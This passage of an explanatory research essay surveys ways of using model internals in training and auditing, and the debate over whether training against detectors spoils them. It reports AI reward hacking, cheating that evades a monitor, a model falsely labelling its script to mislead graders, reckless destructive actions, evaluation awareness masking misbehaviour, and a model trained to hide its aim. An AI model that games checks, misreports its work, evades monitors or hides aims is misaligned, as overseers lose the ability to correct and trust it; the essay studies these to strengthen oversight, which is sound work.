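Real models don't separate traits this neatly, and other researchers' comparisons have been less favourable to preventative steering. Ustaomeroglu and Qu tried a range of strengths and found that their penalty consistently prevented more misalignment than steering did for the same performance on the intended task. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) also warns that preventative steering makes it harder for a model to learn the narrow task.

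Inoculation prompting applies the same idea without using the model's internals. The developer adds an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then removes it after training. The model can then learn to produce the behaviour when instructed rather than by default. Using a persona vector takes more work, so it is justified only if it works better than inoculation prompting.

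### Taking a concept away during fine-tuning

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt, Juang and colleagues introduced in 2025, does the opposite of preventative steering. Researchers find a direction v that represents an unwanted concept and remove it from the activations throughout fine-tuning:

h′ = h − (h·v)v

Here v has length 1. For h = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0), h·v is 3, so h′ = (3, 4) − 3 × (1, 0) = (0, 4). An activation of (7, 4) would also become (0, 4). Since later layers receive the same vector in both cases, strengthening the concept at that point doesn't lower the training loss, and the network has to fit the data without it. After training, the researchers stop removing the direction.

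This works only if the model can fit the data another way. A model can learn to write insecure code by learning particular coding habits or by becoming malicious in general. If training can't use the direction for malice, the model may learn the coding habits instead. But training can rebuild the concept along other directions if the task requires the concept or if it already lies partly along them. For example, if a concept is stored along (0.6, 0.8), the projection above removes only the first component and leaves (0, 0.8).

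Stopping training earlier is a simpler alternative to concept ablation. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) trained models from several families to write insecure code and looked for the last checkpoint before emergent misalignment appeared. On average, the models had learned 93% of the task by then. According to the study, concept ablation offers a better trade-off between learning the task and avoiding misalignment, but someone has to find the right directions for each model. Early stopping needs only a test for misalignment and saved checkpoints.

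### Putting a behaviour where it can be removed

Gradient routing controls where the network stores what it learns during training, so the developer doesn't have to search for a direction. The developer divides the weights into a part to keep, θ_R, and a part to delete, θ_F. Training can update both parts on ordinary examples, but on examples labelled as unwanted it sets the gradient for θ_R to zero, so only θ_F is updated. Deleting θ_F after training should remove the unwanted behaviour.

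Unlike data filtering, routing can tolerate missing labels. Suppose a network's output is r + f, where r comes from the weights to keep and f from the weights to delete, and the unwanted behaviour is an output of 1. Training on labelled examples raises f to 1 and leaves r at 0. When an unlabelled example of the same behaviour follows, the output is already 1, so there is no error to correct and r stays at 0. If the unlabelled examples had all come first, r and f would each have risen to 0.5, and deleting f would have left half the behaviour in place.

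In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) measured this effect by training a small model on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. They left 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled, about 144 million tokens. After deletion, the model performed as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% as many. The leakage was smaller in larger models, although the largest had only 64 million parameters.

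They then trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and routed its articles on biology to one attention head and 64 neurons in each layer. At any level of general knowledge, the resulting model had less knowledge of biology than models trained on filtered data. The method used about 5–6% more compute. Shilov and colleagues tested whether the knowledge was really gone by fine-tuning the model on biology again. Recovering the knowledge took 350 steps, the same as with strict filtering, but only 50 steps after a standard method for removing knowledge from a finished model.

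A developer can serve different users from one model by giving it several removable parts. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues gave a model separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialised programming language. A trusted virologist could use the model with the virology module, and others could use it without. One training run replaced five runs on differently filtered data, and the results were close to those of filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Anthropic, whose researchers collaborated on the method, describes the results as preliminary. It has not used the method in its production models and isn't sure it ever will.

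These experiments remove knowledge, which is easier to label than a motive. An October 2026 preprint comes closer to unintended behaviour. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, applied routing to reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in how its work is scored. Their method, GRAFT, adds two sets of new neurons to a trained model, one to keep and one to delete. A monitor flags some of the model's attempts as hacks, and the update rule is

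update to kept neurons = gradient from unflagged attempts + 0 × gradient from flagged attempts

update to deletable neurons = gradient from unflagged attempts + 2 × gradient from flagged attempts

The method also trains the kept neurons alone on a separate task where these hacks are impossible, so that the model learns to work without the other neurons.

In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B had to combine a list of numbers to reach a target, using each number once. It returned a solution and a test, and earned full reward if the solution passed that test. It could therefore cheat by writing a test that always passes, by deleting the rule against reusing numbers, or by substituting an easier problem. The monitor caught only the tests that always pass.

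| Training method | Hacking after training |
|---|---|
| No intervention | Tests that always pass, on most attempts |
| Penalty for flagged attempts | No such tests, but the rule against reusing numbers deleted on about 26% of attempts |
| GRAFT without the monitor | About 22% of attempts |
| GRAFT | Almost none |

The penalty taught the model to cheat in a way that the monitor couldn't detect. GRAFT left the reward unchanged, so the model had no incentive to hide its cheating. It kept writing tests that always pass, on up to 38% of attempts, but what it learned from those attempts went into neurons that the researchers later deleted. After the deletion, its success rate on a version of the task without any way to cheat was about 16 percentage points higher than the starting model's.

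Ward and colleagues also tried preventative steering and inoculation prompting on this task. Both reduced hacking without eliminating it, and left the model worse at the task than GRAFT did. But when only half of the prompts allowed hacking, inoculation prompting did as well as GRAFT. The researchers also trained a 32-billion-parameter model on coding transcripts that contained hacks. With GRAFT, the model never hacked, even on prompts meant to elicit hacking.

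Gradient routing doesn't require anyone to read activations. The labels come from the data or from a monitor that reads the text, and researchers know where in the network the behaviour is because they put it there. This avoids many of the difficulties of decoding, but the method works only for behaviour that someone can label at least some of the time during training.

### Choosing what the model learns from

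Internal signals can also help fix the training data. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, studied OLMo 2 7B, a model whose training data is public. One stage of its training used 378,341 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair marked as better. After this stage, the model sometimes complied with harmful requests that it otherwise refused if the user added a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words".

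To find the pairs responsible, the researchers calculated two kinds of vector, both from the model as it was before this stage. The behaviour vector b is the average activation on harmful answers minus the average on harmless ones. Each training pair also has a vector d, the average activation on the preferred answer minus the average on the rejected one. A pair's score is the cosine of the angle between them:

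score = (b·d) / (‖b‖ ‖d‖)

For b = (3, 4), a pair with d = (4, 3) scores 24/25 = 0.96, so it pushes the model almost directly towards the behaviour. A pair with d = (−4, 3) scores zero. A negative score means the pair pushes the model towards the opposite behaviour.

Many high-scoring pairs were mislabelled, with compliance with a harmful request marked as preferred and refusal as rejected. The researchers removed the highest-scoring pairs, or swapped their labels, and repeated the training stage. The table compares this way of ranking the pairs with others. With the original pairs and labels, the model gave harmful answers to 7.6% of the test prompts.

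| Ranking method | Harmful answers, 3,000 pairs removed | 30,000 removed | 30,000 swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | 5.1% | 2.9% | 1.7% |
| Language model rating toxicity | 3.5% | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| Gradients | 3.8% | 5.8% | 2.5% |
| Random choice | 6.8% | 6.7% | 5.0% |

Removing 30,000 pairs chosen by activation score cut harmful answers by 63%, and swapping them instead cut them by 78%. When the researchers removed only 3,000 pairs, toxicity ratings and gradients worked better than activation scores, so activation scores are most useful for removing many pairs. Removal had little effect on other abilities, but swapping lowered the model's score on school mathematics problems from 72.5% to about 68%.

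Since the probe only selects the data, the model never trains against the probe's score. Xiao and Aranguri also found a problem that nobody had specified. They compared the model's behaviour before and after this stage on a sample of real user prompts, then grouped the prompts and training pairs by similarity. One group contained harmful requests with detailed instructions, alongside the mislabelled pairs. A person still had to look through the groups to tell this one from those that reflected harmless changes, such as putting titles in bold. The test covered only one harmful behaviour in one family of models, because few developers publish the data needed to repeat it.

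### Goodfire's "intentional design"

Goodfire wants to combine methods like these into a general way to control what a model learns, which it calls intentional design. *Intentionally designing the future of AI* compares adopting it to moving from selective breeding to genetic engineering. The essay names preventative steering, concept ablation fine-tuning and gradient routing among its inspirations, and cites an early result called features as rewards.

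Goodfire's main example is a text in which the model does arithmetic while talking like a pirate. Training on many such texts would improve the model's arithmetic but also make it talk like a pirate all the time. For each sparse autoencoder feature, Goodfire calculates how strongly the text's gradient pushes along that feature's direction. This produces a list of what the model would learn from the text, including arithmetic, pirate speech and incidental habits such as starting sentences with "So". A developer could then accept the arithmetic and reject the rest. Eventually, a language model given written principles might make this choice for every training example.

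According to the essay, deleting the pirate directions from the gradient doesn't work, because talking like a pirate still lowers the training loss and the model learns to do it another way. Goodfire's guiding principle is therefore not to fight gradient descent. Preventative steering follows this principle by supplying the trait from outside the model during training, and gradient routing by letting a removable part of the network learn it. The plan also depends on the feature labels being correct, which the tests of sparse autoencoders described earlier give reasons to doubt.

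Goodfire acknowledges that its current techniques shape only relatively simple behaviours. It also sells such tools to companies that train models. Its page for prospective customers, *Large Language Models*, advertises the 58% cut in hallucinations with "no degradation on performance benchmarks". A customer who ran the trained Gemma without the probes and corrections would get the 10% reduction.

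### Removing an aim that nobody has named

So far, researchers have reduced or removed specific behaviours in models of up to 32 billion parameters, much smaller than frontier models. In nearly every case, they knew what they were looking for and had examples of it. Gemini could check whether Gemma's claims were true, and GRAFT's monitor could recognise one kind of hack. The exception is OLMo's response to added instructions, which nobody had expected. But that behaviour was visible in the model's answers and came from mislabelled examples that a person could read.

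A model with a strategic aim might behave well throughout training because it expects to gain from doing so. A monitor would then have no bad attempts to flag, and researchers would have no openly misaligned version to compare with the original and no activations known to contain the aim. The training examples that produced the aim might also look harmless individually.

GRAFT offers the most encouraging evidence, since it prevented hacks that its monitor couldn't detect. However, those hacks were other ways to cheat on the same task, and the monitor reliably caught the model's preferred way. Karnofsky's example of a big success was a method that uses a system's internals to reliably train out unintended behaviour. Nobody has yet shown that any of these methods can reliably train out an aim that a model conceals.

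## Does training on an internal signal spoil the signal?

Training on an internal signal can spoil it, but nobody yet knows how often this happens. The risk applies to any method that trains a model to lower a detector's reading, such as a reward that subtracts a probe's score. The detector responds to a pattern in the activations that usually accompanies a fault, rather than to the fault itself. Training can therefore lower the reading either by removing the fault or by changing the model so that the fault no longer produces the pattern. Both outcomes earn the same reward, and the developer can no longer use the detector to tell them apart. In some experiments, models trained against a detector have come to evade it.

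Karnofsky (2022), in *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, suggested that decoding might therefore be "of limited use for training, but much more use for testing". If a company has never penalised a system for its internal states, reading them should by default reveal any problems, unless the system is capable enough to anticipate the test and arrange its internal state in advance. He also thought that a company that found a problem this way should conclude that its methods were failing, look for better ones and warn others, rather than just penalise the behaviour and carry on. But he left the question open, suggesting in a footnote that fairly basic training on internals might turn out to improve a system's motives, as judged by more sophisticated methods.

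The objection got its popular name in March 2025, when the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz called training on interpretability techniques "the most forbidden technique". His rule is to train only on a model's output, and never on an analysis of how the model produced it, because people use that analysis to find out when the model is misbehaving. The rule also covers the chain of thought, the text in which many models reason before they answer. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026), an essay that reviews the arguments on both sides, quotes his rule alongside a line that Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." In January 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommended a milder norm, that all else equal, developers should prefer not to train chains of thought to "look nice".

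Yudkowsky and Nate Soares add, in *Why not just read the AI's thoughts?*, that even with a working alarm, people would still have to decide what to do when it goes off. They expect engineers to retrain the AI until the alarm stops. In their view, an AI's interest in subverting its operators follows from having different preferences and being good at spotting advantages, so training can't remove it as if it were a surface trait. This argument is strongest for a very capable system with aims of its own. It applies less to a hallucination probe, since a model can avoid setting off the probe by giving accurate answers and acknowledging uncertainty.

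### Discarding models or retraining them

Suppose a developer has 1,000 candidate models, of which 100 are faulty. A detector catches 90 of the faulty ones and wrongly flags 45 of the 900 sound ones. If the developer discards every flagged model, 865 remain, and 10 of those, about 1.2%, are faulty.

Now suppose the developer trains the flagged models until the detector no longer flags them, and that this fixes half of the 90 caught faults and hides the other half. All 1,000 models then pass, including the 45 with hidden faults and the 10 faulty models that the detector missed at the start. The share of faulty models has fallen from 10% to 5.5%, but the detector can't help find the remaining 55 because it now gives the same reading for every model.

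The result depends on q, the share of caught faults that training hides instead of fixing. After retraining, 1 + 9q percent of the models are faulty, so retraining beats discarding only if it hides at most one of the 90 caught faults. The developer can't use the detector to measure q, because it stops flagging a model whether training fixed the fault or hid it.

MacDermott (2025), in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, made this argument with more pessimistic numbers. In his example, only 10% of models are aligned, and the detector classifies 90% of each kind correctly. If models aren't trained against the detector, half of those that pass are aligned. If they are penalised in training for failing, he expects the aligned share to stay at about 10%, because he assumes that every misaligned model that fails has a close neighbour that is also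 misaligned but passes.

In his analogy, two people each want to give £1,000,000 to a French speaker. Alice asks passers-by to translate "I want a million pounds" into French, and the first to manage it does speak French. Bob puts up a poster advertising the phrase and the prize, so the first person to walk past looks up the translation. Both use the same test, but Bob has given people a reason to pass it without speaking French.

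Discarding models that fail the detector's test can take several attempts, and each could be enormously expensive for a frontier model. In MacDermott's example only 18% of models pass, so a developer would need between five and six attempts on average. The detector may also be much weaker than in his example. If 1% of models are aligned and they are only twice as likely to pass as the others, a model that passes has a 2% chance of being aligned. A commenter pointed out that the attempts aren't independent, since alignment may be so easy that many ideas work or so hard that none do. If none work, a developer in MacDermott's example who keeps trying will get a passing model after ten attempts on average, and it will be misaligned. MacDermott agreed that his argument matters only if some ideas work and others don't.

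A reply to him, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, questions the sharp line between training and testing. Ordinary training objectives already contain many rough measures of alignment, such as whether a person likes an answer. The reply argues that some measures are more useful in training and others when held back for testing, so developers have to decide how to use each one.

### How much pressure reaches the detector?

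The share of faults that training hides should depend on the method. In July 2026, after Goodfire announced a training platform called Silico and reported using it to reproduce its work on hallucinations, people online accused the company of using the forbidden technique. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* (2026) responds to this accusation, and much of its argument depends on the difference between direct and indirect pressure.

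Pressure is direct when the penalty is part of a loss that gradient descent differentiates. If p(h) is the probe's reading of activations h, and θ stands for the weights, the penalty contributes

−λ · (∂p/∂h) · (∂h/∂θ)

to the change in the weights. The first derivative gives the direction in which the activations would have to move to lower the reading, and the second shows which weights would move them that way.

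In reinforcement learning, the change is instead

(r − average r) · ∂ log(probability of the answer)/∂θ

and the probe's reading is just a number inside the reward r. In the previous section's example, two answers had rewards of 0.55 and 0.95 after the probe's penalty. The average is 0.75, so the multipliers are −0.2 and +0.2. The second answer becomes more likely and the first less likely, but no term in the update shows how to write the first answer with different activations. This holds for all the reinforcement learning methods in wide use for language models.

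*The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* accepts that indirect pressure still affects training, which favours any answer with a low reading, whatever the reason for it. The advantage of indirect pressure is also disputed. A commenter on Neel Nanda's essay guessed that it might be worse, because what a model learns from a reward may carry over to other probes, whereas differentiating through one probe probably breaks only that one.

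The methods in the previous section differ in this respect:

| Method | Does training favour a lower reading? | Can gradients pass through the detector? |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on features in the loss | Yes | Yes |
| Probe score in the reward | Yes | No |
| Probe score in the reward, read from a frozen copy | Yes | No |
| Adding or removing a direction during fine-tuning | No | No detector in the loss |
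| Using activations to choose training data | No | No |

When the probes read a frozen copy of the model, as in Goodfire's work on hallucinations, the model being trained can lower the reading only by changing the text it writes. After training, Goodfire's probes still worked as a monitor on the trained model. This is encouraging, but the task made that result easier to get, because honest answers that earned a high reward were easy to find.

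Nanda (2026) makes this point more generally in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. Gradient descent tends to find the easiest solution, so a safeguard doesn't have to be unbreakable. If a model can fit its training data either by learning a narrow habit, at an extra loss of 0.01, or by getting around the safeguard, at an extra loss of 0.05, training should favour the narrow habit. If there is no acceptable alternative to getting around the safeguard, the same safeguard is likely to fail.

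A developer can keep one probe throughout training or retrain it, say, every 100 steps. Retraining would probably make the method more effective, but it worries Nanda more than keeping one probe does. After training against one frozen probe, researchers could probably train a new probe that works. Training against a succession of new probes pushes the model to make the information unreadable to any probe. A commenter replied that if the information has moved once and remained readable, it will probably do so again, so continuing is no riskier than starting was. Nanda thought that the pressure would accumulate and eventually make the information unreadable. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* describes occasional retraining as potentially useful, though it cites a test in which retraining made little difference to how honest the models became.

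When the developer trains against the detector also matters. Suppose each round of further training creates a new fault in 10% of the sound models, and after each round the developer trains until the detector flags nothing, with the same success rates as before. The share of faulty models rises from 5.5% after one round to 10.7% after two and 24.6% after five. This favours training against a detector only once, at the end, and keeping the earlier version for tests.

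Training on the signal may also be safer if it starts early, before a model has any aim to conceal. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* argues that current models are mostly well aligned, and that correcting a mostly aligned model is less likely to make it hide a hostile aim. But the effects of early training may wear off if the model keeps learning. The essay proposes continuing alignment training alongside other training, which would put more optimization pressure on the detector.

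A signal close to the cause of the behaviour should be harder to spoil. In the counting network from the first section, nothing uses the property "at least one input is on", so a probe's reading of it could change while the answers stayed the same. But if a penalty forced the unit h₂ to zero, the answers would have to change, because the network would have one working unit left and one such unit can't compute "exclusive or". Language models have far more spare capacity, and probably few of their parts are indispensable in this way. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu penalised features for misalignment, longer training brought the misalignment back, apparently through other features.

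There is some evidence that such signals help. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* cites an experiment in which a model solved programming problems with access to the function that scored its solutions. A penalty based on a probe eliminated reward hacking in every run, although the probe was only about 80% accurate. A ground-truth monitor that the researchers had degraded to 90% accuracy did worse. The researchers speculate that the probe picked up precursors of the cheating. They also saw signs of evasion in a minority of runs. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that more robust detectors are more useful to train against.

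### Keeping a check in reserve

A second check that is not used in training or selection can still provide evidence, whatever signal the developer trains on. The table adds a second detector to the earlier example, with the same error rates as the first and independent errors.

| Strategy | Models left of 1,000 | Share faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Discard models flagged by the first detector | 865 | 1.2% |
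| Discard models flagged by either detector | 813 | 0.1% |
| Retrain until the first detector is silent | 1,000 | 5.5% |
| Retrain, then discard models flagged by the second detector | 903 | 0.6% |
| The same, if retraining also hid the 45 faults from the second detector | 944 | 4.9% |

Retraining flagged models and then checking them with an independent detector leaves a smaller share of faulty models than discarding those that one detector flags, and it leaves more models to use. Almost all of that benefit disappears if the two detectors fail on the same models. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* therefore requires that measures uncorrelated with the training signal remain available for validation. Correlation can mean that two checks have the same blind spots, or that training against one makes the other worse, and neither is easy to measure. One test would be to plant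 known faults in models, train against one detection method, and see how much worse the other methods become at finding any faults that remain.

The essay favors training on probes over training on the chain of thought, partly because researchers can keep some probes out of training, such as those from other layers or those trained on other data, and can train new ones afterwards. If training moves a computation out of the chain of thought, no monitor that reads only that text will find it. People also rely on reading the chain of thought directly, whereas they have always needed tools to read activations.

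One critic of Nanda reached the opposite conclusion. The critic argued that a developer who trains on behaviour can still check the chain of thought and the activations, but if training on the activations makes the bad behaviour disappear, nothing is left to confirm that it has really gone. Nanda replied that internals provide many signals, so if linear probes fail, nonlinear probes or tools that describe activations in words may still work. Who is right depends on how strongly these tools' failures are correlated, which nobody has established.

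A check can also lose its independence by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that technical errors exposed chains of thought to the oversight signal during the training of Claude models, including Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and that one error went unnoticed for a long time. With Opus 4, the cause seems to have been unclear priorities about whether to avoid such training.

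### Separating beliefs from desires

Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, agrees that training language models directly on interpretability signals is almost certainly a very bad idea. He would make an exception if the tools became so good that no harmful thought could escape detection, but he considers that unlikely. He defends this kind of training for a different kind of system, modelled on the brain.

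Byrnes starts with the example of compassion. People react when they believe a friend is suffering, even if the friend is far away. The brain's reward system must therefore respond to something in the person's learned model of the world, which makes it a kind of interpretability tool inside a training loop. He thinks the loop doesn't ruin the signal because the brain stores beliefs and desires separately and updates them in different ways.

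In a simplified version of Byrnes's design, a vector b holds beliefs about a plan, a vector w holds desires, and the plan's value is w·b. Suppose b = (1, 1), where the first entry means "this will finish the task" and the second means "this will deceive the user". With w = (1, 0), the plan scores 1. A detector reads the second entry and triggers a penalty, which changes w to (1, −2). The plan now scores −1, so the system rejects it, but b hasn't changed and the detector still reads the deception correctly. Only prediction errors can change b, which is why Byrnes considers the design safer. A language model's weights aren't divided this way, so a penalty could change what the detector reads as well as what the model prefers.

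He qualified this on 13 February 2026. If the system already has two deceptive plans, and only one sets off the detector, it may try the other by chance, get a reward and then use that plan more often. The reward still can't directly create such a plan, so he considers the design less obviously doomed than the same training on a language model. He also acknowledges that this arrangement is far from reliable in people, and that the approach may not be viable.

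In the comments, one researcher suggested using gradient routing to apply these rewards only to the parameters responsible for desires. It isn't clear that a language model has such parameters, or that anyone could create them without making the model worse. Another commenter doubted that even the brain has a reward of this kind for anything as complicated as caring about other people's mental states.

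### Should anyone research it, or sell it?

Nanda published his essay in February 2026 in response to criticism of Goodfire. He argues that some aims are easier to specify with internals than with outputs, such as getting a model to do the right thing for the right reason and not just because someone is watching. He also accuses critics of an "isolated demand for rigor". He argues that all training optimizes an imperfect measure of what developers want, and he sees no reason in principle to allow training on outputs but forbid it on activations. He considers it an empirical question whether training on internals does more damage, and he wants researchers to answer it.

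He also questions how much would be lost. At the time of writing, he knew of no lie detector he trusted, and he regarded Anthropic's use of interpretability in its published safety assessments as experimental. If internals aren't yet a reliable test, spoiling them does less harm than the rule implies. But a developer who spoils them now may never find out whether they could have become a reliable test.

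Some critics accepted the research but objected to Goodfire helping frontier companies train on internals for money, when those companies need interpretability as a held-out test. Nanda doubted that this was Goodfire's plan. He thought the large companies could work out the methods themselves, that there were only about five such customers, and that firms adapting open models were a more promising market. The critic who had raised the objection said this was a relief. Another still believed that Goodfire would end up helping to train frontier models, and couldn't see where else its investors expected their profits to come from.

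They also disagreed about how soon frontier companies might adopt these methods. Nanda expected a delay because the companies' training systems are hard to change. A commenter estimated that adding a probe to the reward would take at most a few days, and Nanda conceded that this version would be only fairly annoying to build. He added that a standard reward model, which scores text with a linear readout of its last layer, is already much like a probe, and that using reward models had not obviously harmed interpretability.

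Another critic worried that companies might adopt any useful technique unless somebody had already shown that it hides misbehaviour. If a method seemed to cure reward hacking, they might use it without a held-out detector that they had reason to trust. Nanda answered that outside researchers could easily test whether a technique had broken a tool, though they would also have to show that the tool was important. That is hard to show for a tool whose main value may lie in the future.

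*The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* accepts the rule as a call for caution but not as a ban on every use of internals in training. Most of its favourable evidence comes from tasks where the model could behave honestly and still earn a good reward. It acknowledges that results may be worse where honest solutions are much harder to find. Some of the behaviour that developers most want to remove may arise in those cases.

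### Training a model to be easier to read

Developers could also use training to make a signal clearer rather than to lower its reading. Weight-sparse training does this by limiting a model's connections. Other early attempts don't change the architecture and have so far produced only toy results.

In one informal experiment, a researcher trained small transformers to navigate a grid. The models received only their own moves and the pattern of nearby walls, so they had to work out their position from earlier inputs. Some learned only to predict the next token, while others also learned to predict further ahead. The researcher then froze the models and trained a linear probe to read each model's position in the grid from its internal state. The probe scored about 0.71 on the next-token models and 0.95 on those that predicted further ahead. A more powerful, nonlinear probe couldn't recover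 the missing information from the next-token models, so learning to predict further ahead had done more than make the same information easier to read. The gap was wider in models four times as large.

Three different ways of predicting ahead worked about equally well, which suggests that the benefit doesn't depend on one method. The experiment needed exact labels for the position at every step, and it tested a property that the models needed for their task. Whether a user has withdrawn permission for an action might be a similar property, but a hidden goal is not, because there is no particular reason that predicting ahead would expose one.

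A more direct approach is to train a model and its probe together. A commenter on Byrnes's post mentioned a study that did this for hallucinations, in which the model also became more cautious about its claims without any other training signal for caution. Another commenter proposed rebuilding the probe at every step from labelled examples of honesty and lying, and letting gradients pass through its construction, so that the probe would follow the representation as it changed. The commenter thought this might still fail if the model started storing the distinction in a form that a linear probe can't read. Nobody in the discussion reported trying it.

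A third suggestion in the same discussion is to leave the weights unchanged and have an automatic process improve the model's prompt. People then read the finished prompt to see what the model has learned. The model has to understand the prompt to follow it, which favours clear instructions over a private code. If people give no feedback on safety until the end, the process also doesn't reward hiding anything from them. People can read what was learned only to the extent that they understand the prompt as well as the model does, and the rest of the model stays as hard to read as before.

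## What does a partial understanding of internals buy?

No current tool can show that a model is safe, but existing tools can improve the tests developers already run. Anthropic has used these tools to check whether a perfect score on a safety test was misleading, and Google uses them to screen requests to Gemini using very little compute. How much they add depends largely on whether they catch faults that behavioural tests miss.

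### Repairing a broken test

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic gave it 100 prompts designed to tempt it into misbehaving. In one, an AI assistant has been leaking its company's techniques to students. It learns that a compliance scan will soon expose the leak, and that it could delete the evidence during a maintenance window without leaving a record. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved on about 11% of the prompts. Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved on none, but on more than 80% it remarked that the situation looked like a test. Nobody could tell from its answers how it would have behaved if it hadn't suspected a test. Apollo Research, which ran its own tests of the model, could not rule out that evaluation awareness partly explained the low rate of deception (Fortune, 2025).

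Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the model's safety report, describes a steering experiment. Researchers used a sparse autoencoder to compare an early version of the model with the final one, looking for features that had become more active on safety tests. Four stood out: fake or suspicious content, fictional content, machine-generated text, and discussions of AI safety. They added six related features and four directions computed from pairs of prompts, for example by subtracting the activations on "The following is a real scenario" from those on "The following is a fictional scenario". For each of the 14 directions, they then ran the test while subtracting that direction at every token.

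Subtracting any of the directions made the model less likely to mention a test. Subtracting some of them also made it misbehave, usually on 5% of prompts or fewer and on 8–9% at most. The often-quoted figure of 8% is therefore near the highest of 14 results, not an average. As a control, the researchers subtracted ten randomly chosen features, scaled to the same length as the other features. This reduced the model's remarks about testing by a smaller amount and led to no misbehaviour in 1,000 runs, so chance is unlikely to explain eight or nine failures in 100. The control was less exact for the four directions from prompt pairs, because their lengths varied.

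The effect was smaller or absent on two other tests:

| Test | Answers that mentioned a test, without steering | Misbehaviour without steering | Highest misbehaviour with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tempting prompts | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

These figures don't measure how often Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave in ordinary use. A feature for fake or suspicious content probably also helps a model recognise real fraud, so subtracting it could make the model more gullible as well as less aware of being tested. This would fit the results, since the steered model mostly went along with harmful instructions and did not pursue aims of its own. Steering may also have impaired its reasoning. In the maintenance-window scenario, the steered model deleted the files without discussing whether it should, which is unusual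 even when models misbehave on such prompts. But the 100 prompts closely resembled some that Anthropic had used in training, so the model may have behaved better on them than it would elsewhere, even with its awareness of being tested suppressed.

The researchers also checked whether the features mattered without steering. In 1,000 answers from an earlier version of the model, which misbehaved more often, the strength of the four features only weakly predicted which answers were good. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, gives another reason to think that much of the improvement was real. The model also did better when it had no way of knowing it was being tested. And even with the most effective steering, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved less often than Sonnet 4.

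The experiment therefore gave a rough estimate of how much awareness mattered, based on a score that nobody could interpret before. The alternative may be to give up on the test. Anthropic withheld the full results of a set of tests of Claude Haiku 4.5 involving blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime, because the model recognised them as tests so often. In a passage from its safety report that Simon Willison quotes, Anthropic says it does not trust those tests to represent how the model would behave in a real emergency.

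### The same audit in 2026

Anthropic repeated the steering experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and found modest increases in some kinds of misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts (the standing instructions that a business gives a model). Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes two explanations that Anthropic considered. One is that awareness of testing may hide a willingness to help with misuse that would appear in real use. The other is that considering whether it is being tested may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would do the same in real use and be just as careful.

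Mowshowitz thought it should be fairly easy to find out which explanation is right. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later applied their natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes activations in words, to real conversations that contained suspected misuse, and found little evaluation awareness. This is some evidence against the second explanation, although the NLA can miss awareness that is there.

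Anthropic's later models often seem to recognise tests without saying so. *Section 4a*, an independent summary of the safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, says the model privately considered whether it was in a test in about 29% of audit transcripts. For Opus 4.7, suppressing awareness of being tested increased deception more than it had in other recent models, according to a passage quoted in *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card*. Anthropic also reported "concerning hints" about evaluation awareness in Opus 4.8. In June 2026 it wrote that Claude Sonnet 5's activations seem largely able to distinguish tests from real use, though the effect on the model's behaviour had been modest so far. These results are hard to compare because Anthropic changed the directions and tests it used between audits. Anthropic now treats the question as routine, and its *System Card* (2026) for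 Claude Opus 5 puts the analysis of internals in a chapter on how far readers can rely on the rest of the safety assessment.

Internal readings can also help distinguish a mistake from a knowing violation. In one training task, Mythos Preview had to write a script without using macros. It used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True". A reviewer could see the macro and the false label, but might have attributed them to carelessness. The NLA explanations described the label as a way to mislead whoever was grading the script, which the model's visible reasoning never mentioned. *Claude Fable 5*, a copy of Anthropic's safety report on its June 2026 models, reports a similar finding about Mythos 5. The model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and its activations indicated that it was aware at the time that it was breaking the rules.

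### Searching for a planted aim

In the steering experiments, researchers already suspected what was wrong. An auditing game tests whether researchers can find a problem without being told what it is. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, which another researcher wrote after discussions with Olah, describes an early version from Olah's former team at OpenAI. One researcher altered an image classifier, for instance so that it labelled any picture of a cat and a dog together as a rifle. Another then had to work out the change by inspecting the network, without looking at its errors.

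In 2025 Anthropic ran a larger version with a language model it had trained to exploit flaws in reward models and hide this. Four teams who knew nothing about the training looked for the model's hidden aim, and three found it. Those three used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and prompts designed to make the model reveal its aim. The fourth team, which could only converse with the model, failed. The result doesn't show how much the internal tools contributed, because the successful teams had the training data as well as the weights.

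Later experiments with AI agents as auditors suggest that the sparse autoencoder's training data mattered a great deal. The agents succeeded with an autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed when its training text left out the fabricated documents that had given the model its aim. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the first autoencoder may have worked mainly as a complicated way to search for those documents.

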